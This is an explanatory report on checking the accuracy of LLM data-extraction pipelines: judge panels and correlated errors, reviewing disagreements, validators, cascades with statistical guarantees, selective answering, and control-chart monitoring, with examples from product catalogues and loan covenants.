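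Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

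All nine judges gave the same label for 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong. All nine were also wrong on another 22 items, but they split between the two wrong labels, so a workflow that reviews disagreements would have caught these errors. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. Factual questions about a product should produce fewer such cases.

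### A panel of 21 judges for product attributes

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, tested a panel of 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each, on a task close to the retailer's. They generated 12,726 product descriptions in four languages, each with one attribute value to check. Each judge decided whether the text supported the value, contradicted it or left it unclear.

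The generating program had already given each value an intended label. When the panel's majority agreed with this label, the researchers accepted the label without review. An expert decided the other 1,416 cases. Against the resulting labels, the panel was 95.0% accurate and the best single judge 92.1%. This comparison favours the panel, because its majority counts as correct in every case that the expert didn't review.

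The most harmful mistake is to accept a value that the text doesn't support. The panel did this 235 times, which is 37% of its 630 known errors and 3.5% of all unsupported values. In one case, it accepted that a wall clock had no alarm, but the description didn't mention alarms. In another, it accepted "flexible fit" as the frame type of a pair of safety glasses because the description mentioned their comfort. In these cases, the text often contained something related to the attribute but not the value.

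Error rates of all kinds varied between categories and attributes. The table covers only those with at least 60 products.

| Category or attribute | Error rate | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Wall art | 14.5% | 62 |
| Clocks | 10.6% | 66 |
| Binoculars | 10.1% | 69 |
| Televisions | 8.2% | 98 |
| Swimwear | 1.0% | 98 |
| Microphones | 0.0% | 60 |
| Handle material | 7.5% | 106 |
| Container type | 6.0% | 100 |
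| Number of pockets | 5.6% | 71 |

The samples are small, so the 95% interval for wall art runs from about 8% to 25%, and the categories at the top of such a list are probably there partly by chance. Still, Scarinci and colleagues recommend stricter checks for physical details that descriptions tend to mention loosely, such as handle material.

If the panel worked equally well on the retailer's catalogue, it would accept about 2,800 of the 80,000 wrong values. It would also reject 1.5% of the correct values, or about 61,000, so nearly half of its rejections would be mistaken. Errors in a real pipeline may also be harder to detect than the planted ones, because another model has already treated them as plausible. The judge used by Vedula and colleagues also rejected many reasonable inferences.

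At the prices Scarinci and colleagues paid, checking all 4,000,000 values would cost about $91,000. A panel of three models with three prompts each would cost about 9% as much, and its average accuracy was 93.7%. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Among three-judge panels, three models with one prompt scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%.

### Using disagreement to find errors

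Reviewing the cases where models disagree is an efficient way to find errors that only some of them make. In the product study, the expert found that the original label was wrong in 946 of the 1,416 disputed cases, or 67%. The error rate among accepted cases was about 2.4%, according to a later audit. Reviewing a disputed case was therefore about 28 times as likely to reveal an error as reviewing an accepted one. By reviewing 11% of the products, the expert corrected about 78% of the estimated errors.

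The size of the majority also helps a company decide what to review first.

| Judges who agreed with the majority | Products | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 172 | 65.1% |
| 50–70% | 1,198 | 79.5% |
| 70–85% | 1,398 | 91.1% |
| Over 85% | 9,958 | 98.8% |

Agreement between repeated answers from one model is a weaker signal that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

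When models disagree, a company can use a fixed rule to choose between their answers if it knows which answer is usually right. In the covenant study, the readers found a covenant level in 48 of 60 disputed filings, so recording a level whenever at least one model finds one would be right in most of these cases. For a rare property, such as a medical claim in a listing, the same rule could produce too many false positives.

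A company can find some shared errors without human labels by looking for contradictions in the models' answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* describes asking each model separately about two opposite statements. For example, the retailer could ask whether a tank holds more than 60 oz, and then whether it holds 60 oz or less. Exactly one statement is true, so if two models accept both, they share an error. With the models' tendency to answer "yes" removed, contradictions revealed 30–78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their text answers. The method misses an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

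The same paper tests ways of ranking claims that two models both accept by how likely they are to be false. A detector trained on the models' internal calculations ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar data, but only 64–66% of the time on new datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The detector requires access to the models' internals, which commercial services don't provide.

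### Checking a sample of unanimous answers

A company can measure the remaining shared errors by checking a random sample of the records on which its models agree. If the models' errors are independent, the retailer's pipeline accepts 905,000 answers, of which 0.3% are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, it accepts 939,200, of which 2.1% are wrong. A random sample of 300 accepted answers would contain about one error in the first case and six in the second.

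Scarinci and colleagues had an annotator check 400 accepted cases. The annotator rejected 12 of the 300 on which some judges had dissented and none of the 100 on which all 21 judges agreed. The estimated accuracy of the original labels had been 92.6% when every accepted label was counted as correct, and it fell to 90.5% after the check. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the unanimous labels, or about 140 of 4,612, could still be wrong.

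Unanimous answers were probably more reliable here than in the covenant study because the judges received the full product description and the exact question that the annotator answered. In the covenant study, the pipeline did not give the models some passages, and the prompt left out some kinds of clause. Adding a fifth model with the same text and prompt would not have solved this. The person or model that checks the sample needs the complete document and the company's own definition of a correct answer.

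Gun recommends sampling unanimous "yes" answers, unanimous "no" answers and disputed records separately. In the covenant study, a sample of only the unanimous "yes" answers would have made the pipeline look almost perfect. Readings from all three groups indicated that about 31% of filings state a covenant level, while the four models had reported 23–25%.

Gun also recommends counting the records whose results change in the same way under every model when a company changes a shared rule. Suppose the retailer stops rejecting capacities that lack a unit, and 5,000 products that had no capacity under any model now each have one that all the models agree on. Because the models agree on these products both before and after the change, a review of disagreements would miss them all. Checking a few dozen of the 5,000 would show whether the new capacities are right.

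## Validators, accuracy targets and monitoring over time

Audits and panels of models measure the errors in a finished batch. Companies also want to keep errors out of the database, and to notice when a pipeline that used to work no longer does.

### What each validator catches

Validators are fixed rules in code, so they cost almost nothing to run on every record.

| Check | Catches | Lets through |
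|---|---|---|
| Schema | Missing fields, wrong data types, labels outside the list | Wrong values in the right format |
| Quotation from the source | Values with no basis in the text | Real quotations that don't support the value |
| Totals that must add up | Misread or missing numbers | Errors that cancel out, or a whole table in the wrong unit |
| Record counts | Records lost on the way | Wrong values |
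| Recorded computation steps | Missing filters, wrong joins, sums in place of averages | A plan that misreads the request |

Output that satisfies its schema can still contain many wrong values. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) collected 93,695 real extraction requests from users of a web-scraping library. Most of the researchers work for the company behind the library. The answers satisfied their schemas in 96.5% of cases. Most of them came from GPT-4o-mini in 2025. To test the values, the researchers had GPT-5-nano answer some of the requests again, discarded any output that broke the schema, and compared 100 of the remaining outputs with the web pages by hand. They changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%). GPT-5-nano is a small model, so this result is weak evidence about the best current models.

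Accuracy also depends on the type of source. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the best exact-match accuracy was 83.0% on encyclopedia text, 67.2% on scanned pages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts, although the models received all three as text and rarely broke the schema.

With very large schemas, models tend to produce invalid output, which a validator can detect. *ExtractBench* (February 2026) reported that no frontier model it tested could produce valid output for a financial reporting schema with 369 fields. Its results for another domain are more worrying for a pipeline, because 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content test.

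A schema check also accepts records with missing values if the schema allows null. *VAREX* (2026) describes small models that return the correct structure with most fields left empty. In one family, the model with 800 million parameters left 52% of fields empty, and the one with 2 billion left 27% empty.

### Quotations that must occur in the source

A pipeline can have the model copy the words that support each value, then search for them in the source. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, did this for a company's encyclopedia of about 410,000 tropical plants, aquatic species and pets. The model looked for traits such as adult size and toxicity. Code then checked each quotation and checked that each value was in a permitted list or range.

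| Outcome | Candidate values | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 5,745,167 | 53.0% |
| Model gave no value | 4,062,439 | 37.5% |
| Quotation not found in the source | 1,025,226 | 9.5% |
| Value or trait not permitted | 9,546 | 0.1% |

The quotation check rejected about 107 times as many values as the check on permitted values. A pipeline with only the permitted-values check would have stored most of the unsupported values.

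Even so, a later search found the exact quotation in the source for only 90.1% of the 5.4 million stored values that included a quotation. The filter should have rejected the rest, so a company needs to test its validators as well as its model.

A genuine quotation proves only that the words are in the source. Another language model had written the encyclopedia's text, so a correct quotation could repeat an invented fact. A quotation can also leave out a decisive word. If a listing describes a machine as "not suitable for outdoor use", the quotation "suitable for outdoor use" still passes a check that the words appear in the listing.

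Quotations often support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to each claim. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotations supported the claims.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
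| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of Claude Opus 5's other claims had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of the claims were consistent with the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little. The problem should be smaller for a single value such as a tank capacity, which one short phrase can support. An audit of 100 stored records from Wang's pipeline found that the quotation supported the value in all of them.

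### Correct values that strict rules reject

A strict validator can turn a correct answer into an omission. Gun's covenant pipeline lost a correct ratio because a page break interrupted the quotation. *GRACE* (2026), which generates questions about Canadian law, faced a similar problem because its model often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and skipped the text between them. Lawyers quote statutes this way, but a simple search would have rejected the quotation as invented. GRACE's pipeline therefore also accepts a quotation if each of its parts occurs in the law, and it ignores differences in spacing and formatting.

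*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a stricter rule. A quotation must be one continuous passage of at least two words and eight characters, and the system drops any statement without a valid quotation. This rule may suit fact-checking, but in the catalogue it would reject exact copies such as "67 oz" and "15 bars", which have five and seven characters.

If only one in ten of the values that failed Wang's quotation check was correct, the check removed about 100,000 correct values. A retailer can estimate how many correct values a check removes by auditing a random sample of rejected values, provided the pipeline stores them.

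### Totals that must add up

Data extracted from financial documents can be checked without reference labels, because the items in a table should add up to the printed total. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert seven volumes of public accounts from the Indian state of Karnataka into data. They had no reference labels for the 1,054 pages, so they tested whether the extracted numbers were consistent with each other.

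| Check | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Items add up to their total | 1,634 | 80% |
| The same total matches in two tables | 677 | 96% |
| Both | 2,311 | 84% |

The pipeline reports the page, row and column of each failure, so a person can go straight to the numbers that need checking. For one total on page 3 of the first volume, two of the four columns matched and two did not. When a column does not match, either the total or one of the items could be wrong.

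One misread number can make a whole sum fail, so the 84% is not the share of numbers that were correct. If each sum had 20 numbers and errors were independent, a pass rate of 80% would mean that about 98.9% of the numbers were right.

Checking that totals add up doesn't catch every error. If the pipeline misses the heading "in thousands of dollars", all the numbers in the table are wrong by the same factor and still add up. The totals also still add up if the model swaps the amounts for two items in the same group.

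### Record counts and computation steps

A record count compares how many records entered the pipeline with how many came out. If failed calls dropped 1,300 products from the catalogue, the count would be 1,300 short. But if the pipeline also wrote 1,300 other products twice, the totals would match. Comparing the input and output lists of product numbers would find both the missing products and the duplicates.

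A difference in counts can also be harmless. Wang's database contains 255,286 fewer values than passed the checks, because repeated runs produced duplicate entries and the database kept only one copy of each.

When a model writes a database query to answer a question, software can check the query as well as the answer. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* tested this on 100 questions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and three styles of prompt. The model gave 66 correct answers in total, and 35 of them came from queries that failed the check. For example, a query that doesn't exclude trial accounts may give the right answer today and a wrong one after the next update.

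The 35 probably include some sound queries, because the checker compared each query with a known correct one and could reject a valid alternative. A live system has no correct query to compare with. The paper proposes that the model first write a structured plan that lists the tables, filters and calculations, so software can compare the query with the plan. If the model misreads the request when it writes the plan, a query that follows the plan will still pass.

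### How a cascade works

Validators can't judge whether a product is "suitable for camping". A strong model may do this well, but running it on a million products is expensive. A cascade uses a cheap model for the easy cases:

1. The cheap model gives every product a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be suitable.
2. The strong model labels a sample of the products.
3. Software compares the scores with these labels and chooses a lower and an upper threshold.
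4. The pipeline rejects products below the lower threshold and accepts those above the upper one. It sends the rest to the strong model or a person.

Suppose the cheap model settles 800,000 of the products and agrees with the strong model on 96% of them. The strong model decides the other 200,000, so the overall agreement is

1 − 0.80 × (1 − 0.96) = 96.8%.

The sample in the second step is necessary because a cheap model's scores are not reliable probabilities. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that small language models tended to be overconfident, so an answer with a score of 0.9 often had less than a 90% chance of being correct.

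### What the guarantee covers

LOTUS, the system presented in *Semantic Operators*, lets the user set a precision target, a recall target and a permitted probability of failure. It measures the cascade's precision and recall against the answers of a reference procedure in which the strong model judges every record separately. LOTUS guarantees that the probability of the cascade missing either target is no higher than the user permitted.

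The paper's defaults are 90% for both targets and a failure probability of 20%, so up to one run in five may miss a target. Suppose the strong model would select 100,000 products. A run that meets the targets finds at least 90,000 of them, and the strong model would have rejected at most 10% of the products the run selects.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the answers are correct. In a fact-checking test, the LOTUS cascade was 99.8% as accurate as the reference procedure, but both were right on only about 91% of the claims. If a strong model is right on 95% of yes/no questions and a cascade agrees with it on 95%, the cascade's true accuracy can be anywhere from 90% to 100%. If the disagreements are independent of the strong model's mistakes, its accuracy is 90.5%. The two models can also make the same mistake, for example when both receive the same truncated listing.

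The guarantee is also only approximate for small samples, because LOTUS uses a normal approximation. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) tested SUPG, the earlier method on which LOTUS builds. In some cases, SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the permitted failure probability was 10%. In the LOTUS paper's test of 50 runs, failures stayed below the permitted rate. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* also introduces an alternative, BARGAIN, whose guarantee holds for samples of any size.

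### Targets met and calls saved

Hou and colleagues compared four systems on ten collections totaling 254,369 records. Each system had to agree with the strong model, Qwen 3.6 27B, on at least 95% of records, with a failure probability of at most 5%. The researchers adapted LOTUS to this kind of target. They ran Task Cascade once per collection and the others 100 times.

| System | Cheap method | Runs that met the target | Strong-model calls avoided |
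|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | Smaller language model | 98.2% | 83% |
| BARGAIN | Smaller language model | 98.8% | 49% |
| ScaleDoc | Small classifier trained for each question | 85.0% | 51% |
| Task Cascade | Easier questions devised by an AI agent | 8 of 10 | 79% |

LOTUS looks best on average, but on 489 long contracts it met the target in only 87 of 100 runs. BARGAIN met the target in every run on these contracts but avoided only 11% of the strong-model calls. A company with long legal documents might therefore save little by using a cascade with a dependable guarantee.

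Avoiding calls to the strong model doesn't always save money. Task Cascade cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as running the strong model on everything, mostly because it tests many candidate questions first. A company that reuses the same cascade on many batches could spread the cost of this testing across them.

The savings depend heavily on how clear the records are. With ideal thresholds, every system would have avoided more than 95% of the calls on records where the strong model was most confident, but less than 35% on those where it was least confident.

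An accuracy target can hide poor performance on rare properties. Only 1% of listings contain medical claims, so a filter that rejects every listing would be 99% accurate and meet a 95% target. A recall target prevents this, but Zeighami and colleagues prove that when true cases are very rare, no method can guarantee high recall while keeping precision high.

The thresholds apply only to the collection the sample came from. If the retailer adds new suppliers, the thresholds may no longer meet the target. Hou and colleagues point out that a shift in the cheap model's scores can be detected without new labels, so it can be used as a signal to draw a fresh sample.

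### Newer filters and selective answering

Cascades still need at least one lightweight calculation for each record on every question. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids most of these by grouping records with similar meanings in advance. For each new question, the strong model labels a sample from every group, and the other records in the group get the majority answer. If the sampled answers are too mixed, the system splits the group further or sends its records to the strong model. It needed between 1.28 and 355 times fewer model calls than earlier methods. But an unusual record in a uniform group could get the wrong answer, such as a coffee maker that plugs into a car getting "no" for camping because the sampled machines around it are all for kitchens.

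*Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) instead improves the training of the cheap model. Earlier systems trained it on the strong model's yes/no answers, which look the same for borderline and obvious products. This method trains it on the strong model's confidence, so the cheap model can learn which cases are close.

In selective answering, a pipeline answers only when its confidence is high enough. The two basic measures are coverage, the share of records that get an answer, and the error rate among those answers. Suppose the retailer withholds the least confident 10% of its 4,000,000 values, and these contain 60% of the 80,000 errors. Coverage is then 90%, and the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.9%.

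| | Values | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 3,600,000 | 32,000 | 0.9% |
| Withheld | 400,000 | 48,000 | 12% |

The error rate of the stored values falls from 2% to 0.9%, but the pipeline also withholds 352,000 correct values. Leaving all 400,000 fields empty is worthwhile only if a wrong value does more than about 8.3 times as much harm as an empty one (1 / 0.12). Having people review the fields would recover most of the correct values but take 20,000 hours at three minutes per field. The 32,000 errors to which the model assigned high confidence remain in the catalogue either way.

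### Three ways to monitor a pipeline

A reference set is a fixed group of labelled records that the company reruns on a schedule. Since the inputs never change, any change in the results beyond normal run-to-run variance must come from the model or the rest of the pipeline. A daily audit sample consists of newly processed records that people check by hand. Output shares are percentages that software can calculate for every batch, such as the percentage of capacity fields left empty or of comments labelled as complaints.

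| Change | Reference set | Daily audit sample | Output shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Detects different answers | Detects a large enough rise in errors | Detect a shift in answers |
| Listings get longer and the pipeline truncates them | Misses it | Detects a large enough rise in errors | May show more empty fields |
| The retailer starts selling car parts | Misses it | Detects any large effect on errors | Shift even if accuracy stays the same |
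| New false positives and false negatives cancel out | Detects them if they affect its records | Detects a large enough rise in errors | Miss it |

Comparing errors in the audit sample with errors in the reference set helps to locate a problem. If errors rise in the audit sample but not in the reference set, the likely cause is a change in the incoming records. If they rise in both, the model or the pipeline has probably changed.

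As with an audit sample, engineers need separate records for improving the prompt.

### A control chart for the error rate

A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit, usually three standard deviations from the normal level. Suppose the retailer's normal error rate is 2% and it audits 400 values a day. The upper limit is

2% + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 4.1%.

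Since 4.1% of 400 is 16.4, the chart raises an alarm only on days with at least 17 errors. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the average day has 16 errors, and the chart raises an alarm on just 43% of days. The chance of an alarm within five days is about 94%. While the error rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once in 300 days.

Combining a week of audits makes the chart much more sensitive. With 2,800 values, the limit falls to 2.8%, and a full week at a 4% error rate would exceed it more than 99.9% of the time. The retailer could use both charts, the daily one for sudden failures and the weekly one for smaller changes.

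Output shares need different limits. With a million records a day, the same formula would put the limits for a 2% share at 1.96% and 2.04%, and ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends would constantly push the share outside them. The retailer should instead base the limits on how much the share has varied from day to day in the past.

#### Hundreds of categories

Watching many charts produces many false alarms. A normally distributed measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. A retailer that checks one output share daily in each of 500 categories would get about 1.35 false alarms a day, or almost 500 a year, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

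The retailer could widen the limits to 3.9 standard deviations to keep the daily chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it would then miss more real changes. A shift of three standard deviations in one category would raise an alarm 50% of the time with the usual limits but only 19% with the wider ones. A practical compromise is to use the wider limits for most categories and the usual ones for a few where errors are expensive.

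Splitting the audit sample among categories works poorly. With 20 audits a day in a category, a daily chart would detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% on only about 4% of days.

#### Tests that allow repeated looks

Repeated testing causes false alarms even when only one metric is monitored. If an analyst adds new audits to the old ones every day and applies an ordinary test at the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and keeps rising with further tests.

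BARGAIN avoids this problem with a test based on betting, which also works for monitoring. The retailer starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets that the error rate is above 2%. To look for a doubling to 4%, it multiplies the stake by 2 (4% / 2%) after each wrong value and by 0.98 (96% / 98%) after each correct one. If the true error rate is 2% or less, these bets don't make money on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the retailer looks. In general,

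chance of ever reaching 1/δ ≤ δ.

The retailer can therefore check the stake after every record and stop as soon as it crosses the limit.

This test is slow to detect an increase in errors after a long stable period. After 30 days at a 2% error rate, the stake is so small that a doubling to 4% would take about 25 days to detect. The retailer can restart with $1 every week, but each week then has its own chance of a false alarm. With a limit of $1,000, that chance is at most 0.1% a week, and detecting a doubling that occurs at the start of the week takes roughly 900 audits on average, or a little over two days.

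### What supervisors have asked of banks

Bank supervisors have long expected this kind of monitoring. From 2011, the US Federal Reserve asked banks, in its model risk guidance SR 11-7, to keep testing models in use, compare their outputs with actual outcomes, and review each model at least once a year. It also asked banks to monitor how vendors' models performed on the banks' own results. The Bank of England also asks for regular performance monitoring and independent validation in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024.

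Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank has to check which version applies and whether it covers language models. Neither document sets a maximum error rate or an audit size, so a bank that uses a model to extract covenants from loan contracts would have to choose and justify both.
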